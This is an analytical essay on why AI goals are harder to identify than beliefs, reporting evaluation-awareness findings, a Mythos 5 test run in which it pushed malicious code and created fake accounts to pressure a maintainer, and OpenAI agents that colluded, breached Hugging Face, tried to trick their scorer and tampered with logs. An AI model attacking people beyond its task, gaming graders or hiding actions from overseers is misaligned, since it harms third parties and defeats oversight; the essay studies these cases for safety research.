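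Anthropic reported how often internal readings connected Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. The model was released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from a set of automated tests, and a judge rated it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more indicating such a connection. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 was rated 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Ratings from 2 to 5 include cases where the model recognised the test but did nothing about it, so Mythos 5.2 may recognise tests more than 43% of the time.

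The score doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

An outside experiment suggests that evaluation awareness can have a large effect on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Fable 5.2, released alongside Mythos 5.2, from 34% to 7%. The rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative and chose this line because it had been the most informative in an earlier study. The line may also have hinted at what the tester wanted. But if the result holds up, a low cheating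 rate in a recognisable test is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### An attack on someone the model called simulated

A model can behave worse if it holds the related belief that the people it is dealing with are simulated, because it may then see no harm in attacking them.

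In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

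The model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", meaning characters invented for the exercise. Either it believed this and was wrong about the facts, or it didn't and was willing to harm a real person to finish a task. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, as of August, AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional.

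To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode for AISI. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then applied up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Finally, they either asked the model directly about the maintainer or let it continue, with another AI simulating the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

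After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. It stopped in most runs only after the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25.

Correcting what the model said about its target therefore didn't change its conduct, while an outright prohibition usually did. This is good evidence that the model didn't attack only because it had its facts wrong. It doesn't prove that the model believed the maintainer was real during the attack, because the answers came from separate questioning and a model may represent its situation differently in the middle of a task. Similarly, the small maze agent walked into walls even though it could say that the way was blocked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment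 training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. But the result depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

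### Reasoning that leans towards the task

The researchers also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave when it said the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. In the most common one, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise, though human programmers often keep such files. Sometimes the model argued that the environment must be artificial because its clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

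Järviniemi and colleagues see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the model's assessment of the facts leans towards whatever would let it finish the task acceptably. They argue that lack of ability doesn't explain the invalid arguments, because Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. They add that all the invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

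The second argument is weaker than it looks. Because the maintainer was real, bad arguments would tend to favour the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whatever the model wanted. A further experiment is more persuasive. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of 25 replays, and it called the maintainer simulated more and more often as its attack went on. But another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in those replays and judged that the observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of them, and for a link in only one.

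The replay was a simulation, so a model that sensed this would have been right. But only 9% of runs included reasoning by Mythos 5 about whether the results of its actions were simulated.

If the reasoning was motivated, the researchers think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but they say this is difficult to analyse. They also lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. A model trying to finish its task and one trying to get a high score from a grader could have reasoned in the same way. Højmark and colleagues could distinguish such motives in o3 only by training copies of it to hold opposite beliefs about what its grader wanted.

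The investigation relied on the model's behaviour, its written reasoning and its answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify the reasoning and the answers. Readings of the model's internals might have helped. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview, an earlier model, reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from a grader but left this out of its written notes.

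Anthropic had also examined Mythos 5's internals before the incident. The model's system card, published in June 2026, reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This evidence came from other tests, so it can't establish what the model thought about this maintainer. It also concerns the model's beliefs and leaves its motives open, since an agent can knowingly break rules out of eagerness to help, indifference to the rules or something else.

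### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often various models would attack someone unconnected with the task. They also examined the reasons stated in the models' written reasoning for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
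| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but probably for different reasons. If their written reasoning is accurate, GPT-5.5 held back mainly because the attack looked too difficult, so it might have attempted it in an easier setting. An investigator who looked only at behaviour would have missed this difference.

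A model's reasons may depend on what it believes about the exercise. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The newer models' low attack rates may therefore reflect better aims or greater skill at recognizing tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate, on the other hand, may overstate how often it would attack a real person, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

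Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident alongside AISI's. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement in newer models. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently credit better alignment. To settle the question, someone would have to observe the newer models when they don't think they are being tested.

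### OpenAI's agents and their scorer

In another incident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI initially reported that the agents did this to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded instead that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the program that scored their answers worked.

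METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

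This sequence of events supports METR's conclusion. Agents that could already cheat on every problem had little need for stolen solutions, but they did need to know what the scorer would accept. However, METR based its conclusion on what the agents did and wrote, and describes it only as their apparent motive. Of the transcripts the investigators examined, 7% were spoofed, so part of the written record was unreliable. The agents also did not all behave alike. *Brief independent investigation* quotes one that refused to take part and called another agent's actions malicious.

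Even if METR is right, an agent probably wants to know how a scorer works as a means to something else. It might want a higher score, or it might want to complete its task and treat the score as the definition of success. METR's finding comes closer to identifying the agents' plan than their final preferences. Similarly, a firm that caught its purchasing agent studying how the firm audits orders would know what the agent was trying to learn, but not what the agent meant to do with the knowledge.

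### The limits of learning from incidents

In the audits of planted goals, someone knew the goal and could tell the investigators whether they had found it. Nobody can do that for Mythos 5 or OpenAI's agents. Two teams that reach the same conclusion from the same transcripts may be making the same mistake. METR has called for structured investigations into which "motives" drive serious misbehaviour and how training produced them. Training records would at least give investigators evidence that doesn't come from the model's own account.

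The cases are also unrepresentative, because investigators studied them after something had gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but the motives behind them may be more common. The search would miss a model with the same tendency to put its task first if that model could complete the task by legitimate means.

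A model's stated beliefs can also affect which cases are discovered. In the four incidents, unlike in AISI's, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after the incidents.

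## Theory of why goals are harder to identify than beliefs

Goals may be harder to read than beliefs because of what goals are, or only because people have worked on beliefs for longer and with better data. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for both explanations, and some have proved theorems about how much an agent's behaviour can reveal. Several of these theorems suggest that beliefs are as hard to identify as goals.

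### Labels for beliefs and labels for goals

The simplest explanation is that researchers can use facts about the world to label a model's beliefs, but not its goals. Even for beliefs, this method assumes that the model knows the facts. For example, researchers who use an atlas to label a model's belief about where Paris is assume that the model has the location right. The assumption is safe for capable models and easy facts, but it fails whenever the model is mistaken. Chalmers also points out that the truth is much harder to establish in realistic cases than in artificial ones such as Othello.

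A similar assumption about goals, that a model wants whatever its developer trained it to want, is usually the very thing researchers are trying to test. Hardly anyone doubts that a large language model knows where Paris is, but people look for hidden goals because they doubt that training worked as intended. A researcher who had labelled the late version of o3 as "wants to serve its users" would probably have been wrong.

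Planted goals and recorded choices provide better, though imperfect, labels. The lack of labels explains much of why goals are harder to identify than beliefs, but researchers can improve this evidence, so the lack doesn't show that goals are unreadable.

### What a state correlates with and what it brings about

Chalmers draws a deeper distinction, between information and use. Most theories of what an internal state represents rely on one or both. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. For example, some neurons represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. On the use principle, what a state represents depends on what it brings about. The standard example is that a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true.

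Truth probes measure the information that internal states carry about the world. This suits beliefs, since a belief about rain ought to correlate with rain. But a desire to stay dry need not correlate with the weather. People want to stay dry on sunny days too, and someone who is already soaked may want it most. A researcher who searched only for states that track the weather would therefore miss the desire.

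Researchers can study how a system uses an internal state by altering the state and observing what the system does. In Chalmers's example, amplifying some activity makes the system talk about cats or seek them out, which is some evidence that the activity represents cats. But the system may want cats, or it may now believe that its user wants them. A researcher could tell the system that the user is allergic to cats to help distinguish these possibilities. If the behavior then stopped, the system was probably trying to please the user.

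Use matters for beliefs as well, so the contrast between belief and desire isn't absolute. Chalmers describes an experiment by Meng and colleagues that identified a belief almost entirely by its effects. They found the layer that mattered most when a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and retrained it to produce "Rome". The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called", so the new belief, if it was one, worked in only one direction.

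Probes also don't have to be trained on facts about the world, since Gilg and colleagues used a model's own choices. Still, a researcher can partly identify a model's beliefs from how its internal states correlate with the world, but can learn almost nothing about its desires that way. More data won't remove this difference, because it comes from what desires are.

### Carrying an umbrella

A small example shows how beliefs and desires combine to produce a choice. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever

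p × L > 1

Suppose an agent takes its umbrella when pL > 1, where p is the probability it gives to rain, L is how much it dislikes getting wet, and 1 is the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. Someone who sees the agent leave with its umbrella can't tell whether it is nearly sure of rain and minds getting wet only a little (p = 0.9, L = 2) or thinks rain is unlikely and hates getting wet (p = 0.2, L = 9). The product pL is 1.8 in both cases, so the agent makes the same choice.

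Suppose a reliable probe shows that p is 0.2. Then L must be more than 5, which rules out the agent that minds only a little. To find L more precisely, the researcher can show the agent different forecasts and see when it stops taking the umbrella. If it takes the umbrella when p is 0.12 but not when p is 0.10, L is between 8.3 and 10. Højmark and colleagues did something similar with o3's beliefs about its grader.

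p and L play the same role in the formula. A researcher who already knew that L was 9 could infer that p was above 0.11, and one who could vary L could use it to find p. But in practice it is easier to show an agent a new forecast than to change how much it minds the rain, which is a good reason to start with beliefs and use them to find goals.

But all this assumes that the agent follows the rule. An agent that sometimes forgets its umbrella will seem to mind the rain less than it does.

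### An agent that wants the opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without that assumption. They were thinking of an AI that watches a person to learn what the person wants. They describe the person by a reward function, R, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If f is the planner and π is the policy, a complete list of what the person does in every situation, then

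f(R) = π

Now imagine a contrary planner, g, that treats every reward function as f would treat its opposite, so that g(R) = f(−R). It follows that

g(−R) = f(R) = π

Someone who wants R and plans sensibly therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite of R and plans perversely.

Knowing the agent's beliefs doesn't resolve this. Suppose two agents both think the chance of rain is 0.2, and the umbrella keeps them completely dry.

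| Agent | Value of taking the umbrella | Value of leaving it | Option it picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes rain and plans sensibly | −1 | −1.8 | The better one |
| Likes rain and plans perversely | +1 | +1.8 | The worse one |

The perverse agent enjoys carrying an umbrella, would enjoy getting wet even more, and always picks the option it values less. Both agents take the umbrella, and both stop taking it when the forecast chance of rain drops below the same threshold, just over 11%. Varying p therefore shows how large L is, but not whether the agent likes or dislikes getting wet, even with a perfect probe for p.

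Other explanations fit equally well. The agent may have no preferences and follow the rule "take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 11%". Or it may value only performing whatever action it performs at each moment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out these seemingly far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones, as scientists usually do. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Turning a sensible explanation into its perverse counterpart takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. Any planner and reward that fit must together generate the whole policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The explanation with no preferences is among the simplest because it adds almost nothing to that description.

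More observation doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy perfectly. The argument does depend on measuring complexity in a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the empty ones. As evidence, they mention that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A true account of people's biases would have to include many such details.

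They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable planning, and that observers can't learn these from observation alone. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

One such assumption is hard to avoid. Chalmers finds it plausible that part of having beliefs and desires is acting to bring about what one desires, given what one believes. Anyone who accepts this can rule out the perverse agent, because something that reliably keeps itself dry wants to be dry. But the assumption isn't enough to identify ordinary mistakes. An agent that leaves its umbrella at home before a storm may have forgotten it, or may not mind the rain.

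The ambiguity matters less to someone who only wants to predict the agent, since both explanations predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's AI would act on the reward it inferred, so inferring the wrong one could be disastrous. For a firm, the ambiguity would matter if its agent became better at planning. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps ordering from an expensive supplier. A more capable version should stop if the cause is carelessness, but will find better ways to favour the supplier if that is the agent's goal.

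The same ambiguity affects beliefs, so the theorem doesn't show that they are easier to identify from behaviour. An agent known to hate rain may take an umbrella because it expects rain, or because it expects sunshine and chooses actions that work against its preferences. But beliefs can be checked against the world. The training objective in Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method didn't determine which end of the scale meant "true", and some questions with known answers were enough to settle it. No list of facts could show in the same way which end of a preference scale means "wanted".

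### What a capable agent must have learned

Another theorem seems more favourable to identifying beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment.

Their environment has a limited number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and each action has a fixed probability of leading to each next state. A "world model" is an estimate of those probabilities. The agent receives goals such as reaching one state and then another, or achieving either of two things. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is between 0 and 1.

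Richens and colleagues estimate the probabilities by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. For example, an agent may have to commit either to a sticky door opening on at least six of ten pushes or to it opening on five or fewer. If it commits to six or more, the door probably opens more than about 55% of the time. Repeating this with different cut-offs narrows the estimate. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

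|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If δ is 0.1 and the true probability is 50%, an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps reveals the probability to within about 7.5 percentage points. An agent that can handle goals of 1,001 steps reveals it to within about 2.4 points.

The method also worked when agents broke the assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model stayed low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where an agent sees only part of the state and to cases with randomness.

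An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without learning these probabilities, so its behaviour reveals nothing about them. For other agents, the proof shows that the probabilities can be recovered from their behaviour, but not that the agents use them to plan. The method also recovers the true probabilities, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues note that it would recover the agent's own model if they instead assumed that the agent is nearly optimal according to that model.

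More importantly for the comparison with goals, the researcher has to know the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a world model. Their method infers the world model from behaviour and a goal. Inferring a goal requires a variety of environments, and inferring a world model requires a variety of goals. In theory, then, the two inference problems are much alike.

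The requirement also means a hidden preference could mislead the researcher. If the agent with the sticky door secretly prefers doors to stay shut, it may commit to five openings or fewer regardless of the true probability. The estimate would then be wrong because the researcher was wrong about the goal.

The theorem supports the argument about labels. Two agents that can both achieve many long goals in the same environment must have learned roughly the same probabilities, but the theorem does not imply that their final preferences are similar. So the more capable an agent is, the more safely researchers can use the truth as a label for its beliefs, but its capability gives them no label for its goals.

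### Known goals and unknown beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well an observer who knows an agent's goal can infer its beliefs and predict its choices in a new setting. They assume that the observer can see the score the agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent always chooses what it believes is best. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the setting where people have observed it. Its beliefs about other settings may still be uncertain.

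Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of the patients it has seen, 40% had blood pressure at a certain level. Among those patients, A always worked and B worked half the time. The AI will now treat people who all take a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will it prefer?

We can't tell this from the records, because nobody has seen what A or B does for the other 60% of patients once the second drug has changed their blood pressure. If the AI believes that A would fail and B would work for every one of these patients, it expects A to work for 40% of all patients and B for 80% (20% plus 60%). If it believes the reverse, it expects A to work for everyone and B for 20%. Its expected advantage for A could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, and every value in that range is consistent with its behavior so far.

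Sometimes the observer can rule a choice out. Suppose 90% of the patients already had the right blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. Then A would work for at least 90% of patients and B for at most 55%, so a grounded AI would not choose B. In general, the more often the new conditions occurred in the old setting, the more predictable the AI is. Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

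These results count against the simple claim that behaviour reveals beliefs better than goals. Armstrong and Mindermann show that goals remain ambiguous even when the observer knows everything about the environment. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing the goal doesn't remove the ambiguity about beliefs either. If beliefs are easier to identify, it must be because researchers can learn more about them by looking inside the agent or by checking them against the facts. In the medical example, accurately reading what the AI expects the drug combination to do would settle the question.

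### Naming the parts of a machine

Both of those arguments assume that the observer cannot look inside the agent. *Learning human preferences*, a forum post that builds on Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, argues that a similar ambiguity arises even for an observer who can. The post distinguishes knowing how a system behaves, knowing its algorithm, and knowing what each part of the algorithm means.

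Suppose a researcher has a complete diagram of an agent, in which observations feed into two modules and both feed into a third that selects actions. One of the first two modules holds the agent's beliefs and the other its preferences, but the diagram would look the same if their names were swapped. Choosing the simplest labelling doesn't help, because some of the simplest labellings assign nearly the whole agent to one module and leave the others almost empty.

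The post suggests adding assumptions about beliefs and preferences, such as that preferences change more slowly. That assumption is not reliable on its own, since a model's belief that Paris is in France may last as long as any of its preferences. Checking what each module responds to would be better. A new forecast should change an agent's estimate of the chance of rain but not how much it dislikes getting wet. If a researcher finds one module that changes with the evidence and another that doesn't, the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" can no longer be swapped between them.

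A commenter on the post raises the further possibility that preferences are something onlookers calculate from the program rather than a part of it. Another commenter replies that preferences make behaviour much easier to describe. When hockey teams switch ends for the second period, it is simpler to say that each still wants to score than to describe all their movements from scratch. But an explanation can be useful to onlookers even if it doesn't correspond to any module that a probe could find.

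Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't identify beliefs or desires from internals without also studying behaviour in many different situations. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for practical purposes. A purchasing agent might accept that a delivery will be late, and order early, while thinking that it will probably arrive on time. A truth probe might give the same reading whether the agent believes the delivery will be late or only accepts it. To tell which, researchers would have to change what depends on the delivery, since the stakes should affect what the agent accepts, while its beliefs should depend on the evidence.

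They compare this to research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Scientists at first studied the fish's responses by applying signals across the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that broad signals were mainly for communication and that prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

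Friedman and Duede have found few attempts to identify desires in language models from their internals, and they suspect that perfect access to those internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying desires. One account they discuss lists eight signs of desire, including tendencies to act for the desired thing and to notice information about it. Some of these signs can be seen only over a range of situations.

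Their argument is a useful correction, but it applies to beliefs as well as desires, so it doesn't remove the difference between them. Behavioural evidence also can't replace evidence from internals, because it leaves the ambiguities that Armstrong and Mindermann describe and because, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, a model may change its behaviour when it detects that someone is observing it. The most convincing studies, such as Gilg and colleagues' work on characters, combine both kinds of evidence.

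### Solving for belief and desire together

Some philosophers would object to reading beliefs first and goals afterwards. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows every fact about a man called Karl as a physical system and has to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meaning of his words. Davidson had set a harder version a year earlier, in which the interpreter knows only the person's behaviour.

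On this approach, the interpreter looks for the set of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of Karl. Changing one part of the solution can require changes elsewhere, as with p and L in the umbrella example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the view that no single solution is ever correct. The philosopher McCarthy agrees that Davidson's and Lewis's constraints allow many incompatible solutions, but argues that a fairly modest set of further principles can decide between them. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's call for normative assumptions, though McCarthy is more confident that people can find the right ones.

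Dispositionalists go further and define belief and desire in terms of each other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote Stalnaker's version in *AI Wellbeing*. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. If this is right, a researcher who has no idea what an agent wants can't really know what it believes.

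Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but only suggestive evidence that they have stable dispositions to act. On the view that beliefs and desires come as a package, a model could therefore have accurate representations but no beliefs, and truth probes would be detecting something real that didn't yet count as belief.

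Representationalists disagree, because they hold that beliefs and desires are states inside the agent, which may have their own contents and causes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind hold some form of this view about belief. A representationalist can accept that a belief has to guide action without accepting that identifying the belief requires knowing all of the agent's desires.

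Beliefs and goals may not be equally hard to measure, even if they are defined together. In the umbrella example, p and L affect behaviour only in combination, but a researcher can change the forecast without changing L. If a state inside the purchasing agent reliably tracks late deliveries and affects its orders, the firm can also learn from that state without deciding whether it is a belief.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) said that he had posed the problem too individualistically in the original paper, as if Karl were a unique being. AI systems offer unusually good opportunities to look beyond the individual, because developers can copy a model and give each copy different beliefs, which nobody could have done with Karl.

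### Whether there is a separate goal to find

A more radical explanation is that goals are hard to find because many AI systems don't contain any. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise "goal realism", the view that an agent's goal is a distinct thing inside it that explains its behaviour. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that training gives a system many habits that become active in different situations, and that "it has a goal" is a convenient way to summarise the resulting pattern of behaviour.

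They were replying to an argument that training is likely to produce schemers (AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims) because there are more possible schemers than honest systems. Belrose later explained that their main objection to that argument doesn't depend on goal reductionism. But goal reductionism bears directly on the search for goals.

One proposed reason goals are harder to identify than beliefs is that training puts little pressure on a system to develop a separate "goal slot" that someone could find and read. A system with a replaceable goal would need to keep knowledge and skills that might be useful for any possible goal, and specialising in the tasks that come up in training usually takes fewer resources.

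They also argue that an explicit objective inside a system may not be its goal in any useful sense. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model suggests many plans for an operation, a second network estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick odd ones that happened to get low estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, as a clever agent trying to avoid lawsuits might. An investigator who found the second network could therefore mistakenly conclude that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits.

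Belrose and Pope take their last example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, which are also small black dots. It could be aiming at flies or at dots, and either goal would have fed its ancestors equally well. Belrose and Pope say there is no precise answer as to which goal it has, because goals are human abstractions from patterns of behaviour.

This problem also applies to beliefs, since one could equally ask whether the frog believes a fly or a dot is in front of it. Experimenters can learn more by showing the frog dots that aren't flies. If it keeps snapping at them, it isn't responding selectively to flies, though the results may never single out one exact description of its aim.

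Several readers disputed goal reductionism in the replies to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* on the Alignment Forum. One pointed out that some people seem to have internal goals, and that changes to their brains could presumably make them pursue different ones just as coherently. Another objected to the claim that goal realism leads only to unfalsifiable speculation, arguing that this would be true only if interpretability tools never became good enough to show whether an AI has such motives, which nobody can yet know. A third asked why systems trained directly to achieve long-term outcomes wouldn't learn to reason about how to achieve them.

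The experiments so far give each side some support. The Sokoban agent's plans and the preference direction in Gemma are hard to reconcile with the view that these models contain nothing like a goal. But Gemma's preferences changed with the character it played, and the small maze agent's moves didn't closely follow any ranking of outcomes. Such systems may have goals in some situations and only habits in others.

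If a purchasing agent turned out to be a collection of habits, it could still cost the firm money by favouring one supplier whenever it drafted a contract. The agent would have no final preference for the firm to discover, so the firm would instead need to know which habits affect how the agent handles a new kind of order.

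## Economic models of what verified beliefs are worth to a principal

A firm may never find out exactly what its purchasing agent wants. In simple cases, economists can calculate how much a principal loses by not knowing this, and how much of that loss it avoids by learning what the agent believes. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, cites a result from the economists Laffont and Martimort. If an agent has no private information, its principal can write a contract that makes it do exactly what the principal would have done, even when their aims conflict. LaCroix concludes that agency problems are mainly problems of information.

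This doesn't settle the firm's question, because an agent with no private information also has no secret aims. A contract also needs some means of enforcement. Even a firm that reads its agent's beliefs perfectly gains nothing if it can't change an order, limit the agent's spending or give the agent a reason to act differently.

### What an agent can hide and what it can fake

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, adapt the economics of delegation to AI agents. They describe an agent by its type, which has four parts:

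- the actions it is able to take;
- the payoff it assigns to each action in each state of the world;
- its belief about which state it is in;
- the source of information it will consult before it acts.

For a purchasing agent, the payoffs would include any favouritism towards a supplier, and the source of information might be customer reviews. The firm commits to a set of rules, the agent reports its type, and the agent then learns more about the state and acts. A report can be anything the agent does before the firm decides how far to trust it, including how it performs on a test. The firm therefore has to guard against an agent that deliberately does badly on a test and later uses the abilities it hid.

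An agent can't make every false claim. A French speaker can fail a French exam on purpose, but nobody can pass one by pretending to speak French. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied settings where what is true of an agent determines which messages it can send. Bergemann and colleagues apply the idea to capabilities, which an agent can hide but not fake. An agent with good information can likewise pretend to know less than it does. They prove that under these conditions the firm loses nothing by considering only rules that make it worthwhile for agents to report honestly and follow instructions.

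Bergemann and colleagues assume that agents who differ only in what they want can all make any claim, so a disloyal agent can say it is loyal. A reliable reading of an agent's beliefs would stop it from pretending to know less than it does, but only a reliable reading of its goals would directly expose a false claim of loyalty.

### One order and two possible agents

Suppose the right amount to spend on an order is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10,000. Only the agent will find out the right amount before it orders. Let θ be the right amount and a the amount the agent spends, both in units of £10,000, so θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The firm's loss is (a − θ)². Spending £2,000 too much gives a loss of 0.04, four times the loss from spending £1,000 too much.

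The agent wants to spend θ + b, where b is its bias. There is an even chance that b is 0, in which case the agent wants what the firm wants. Otherwise b is 0.2, and the agent wants to spend £2,000 too much on every order, perhaps because it favours an expensive supplier.

If the firm lets the agent spend freely, the average loss is half of 0.04, or 0.02. If it ignores the agent and always spends £5,000, the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, so the firm does much better using the agent even though it may be biased.

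The firm can do better with a spending cap, c. An agent with bias b then spends θ + b until it reaches the cap, and spends c on anything dearer. Its average loss is

loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

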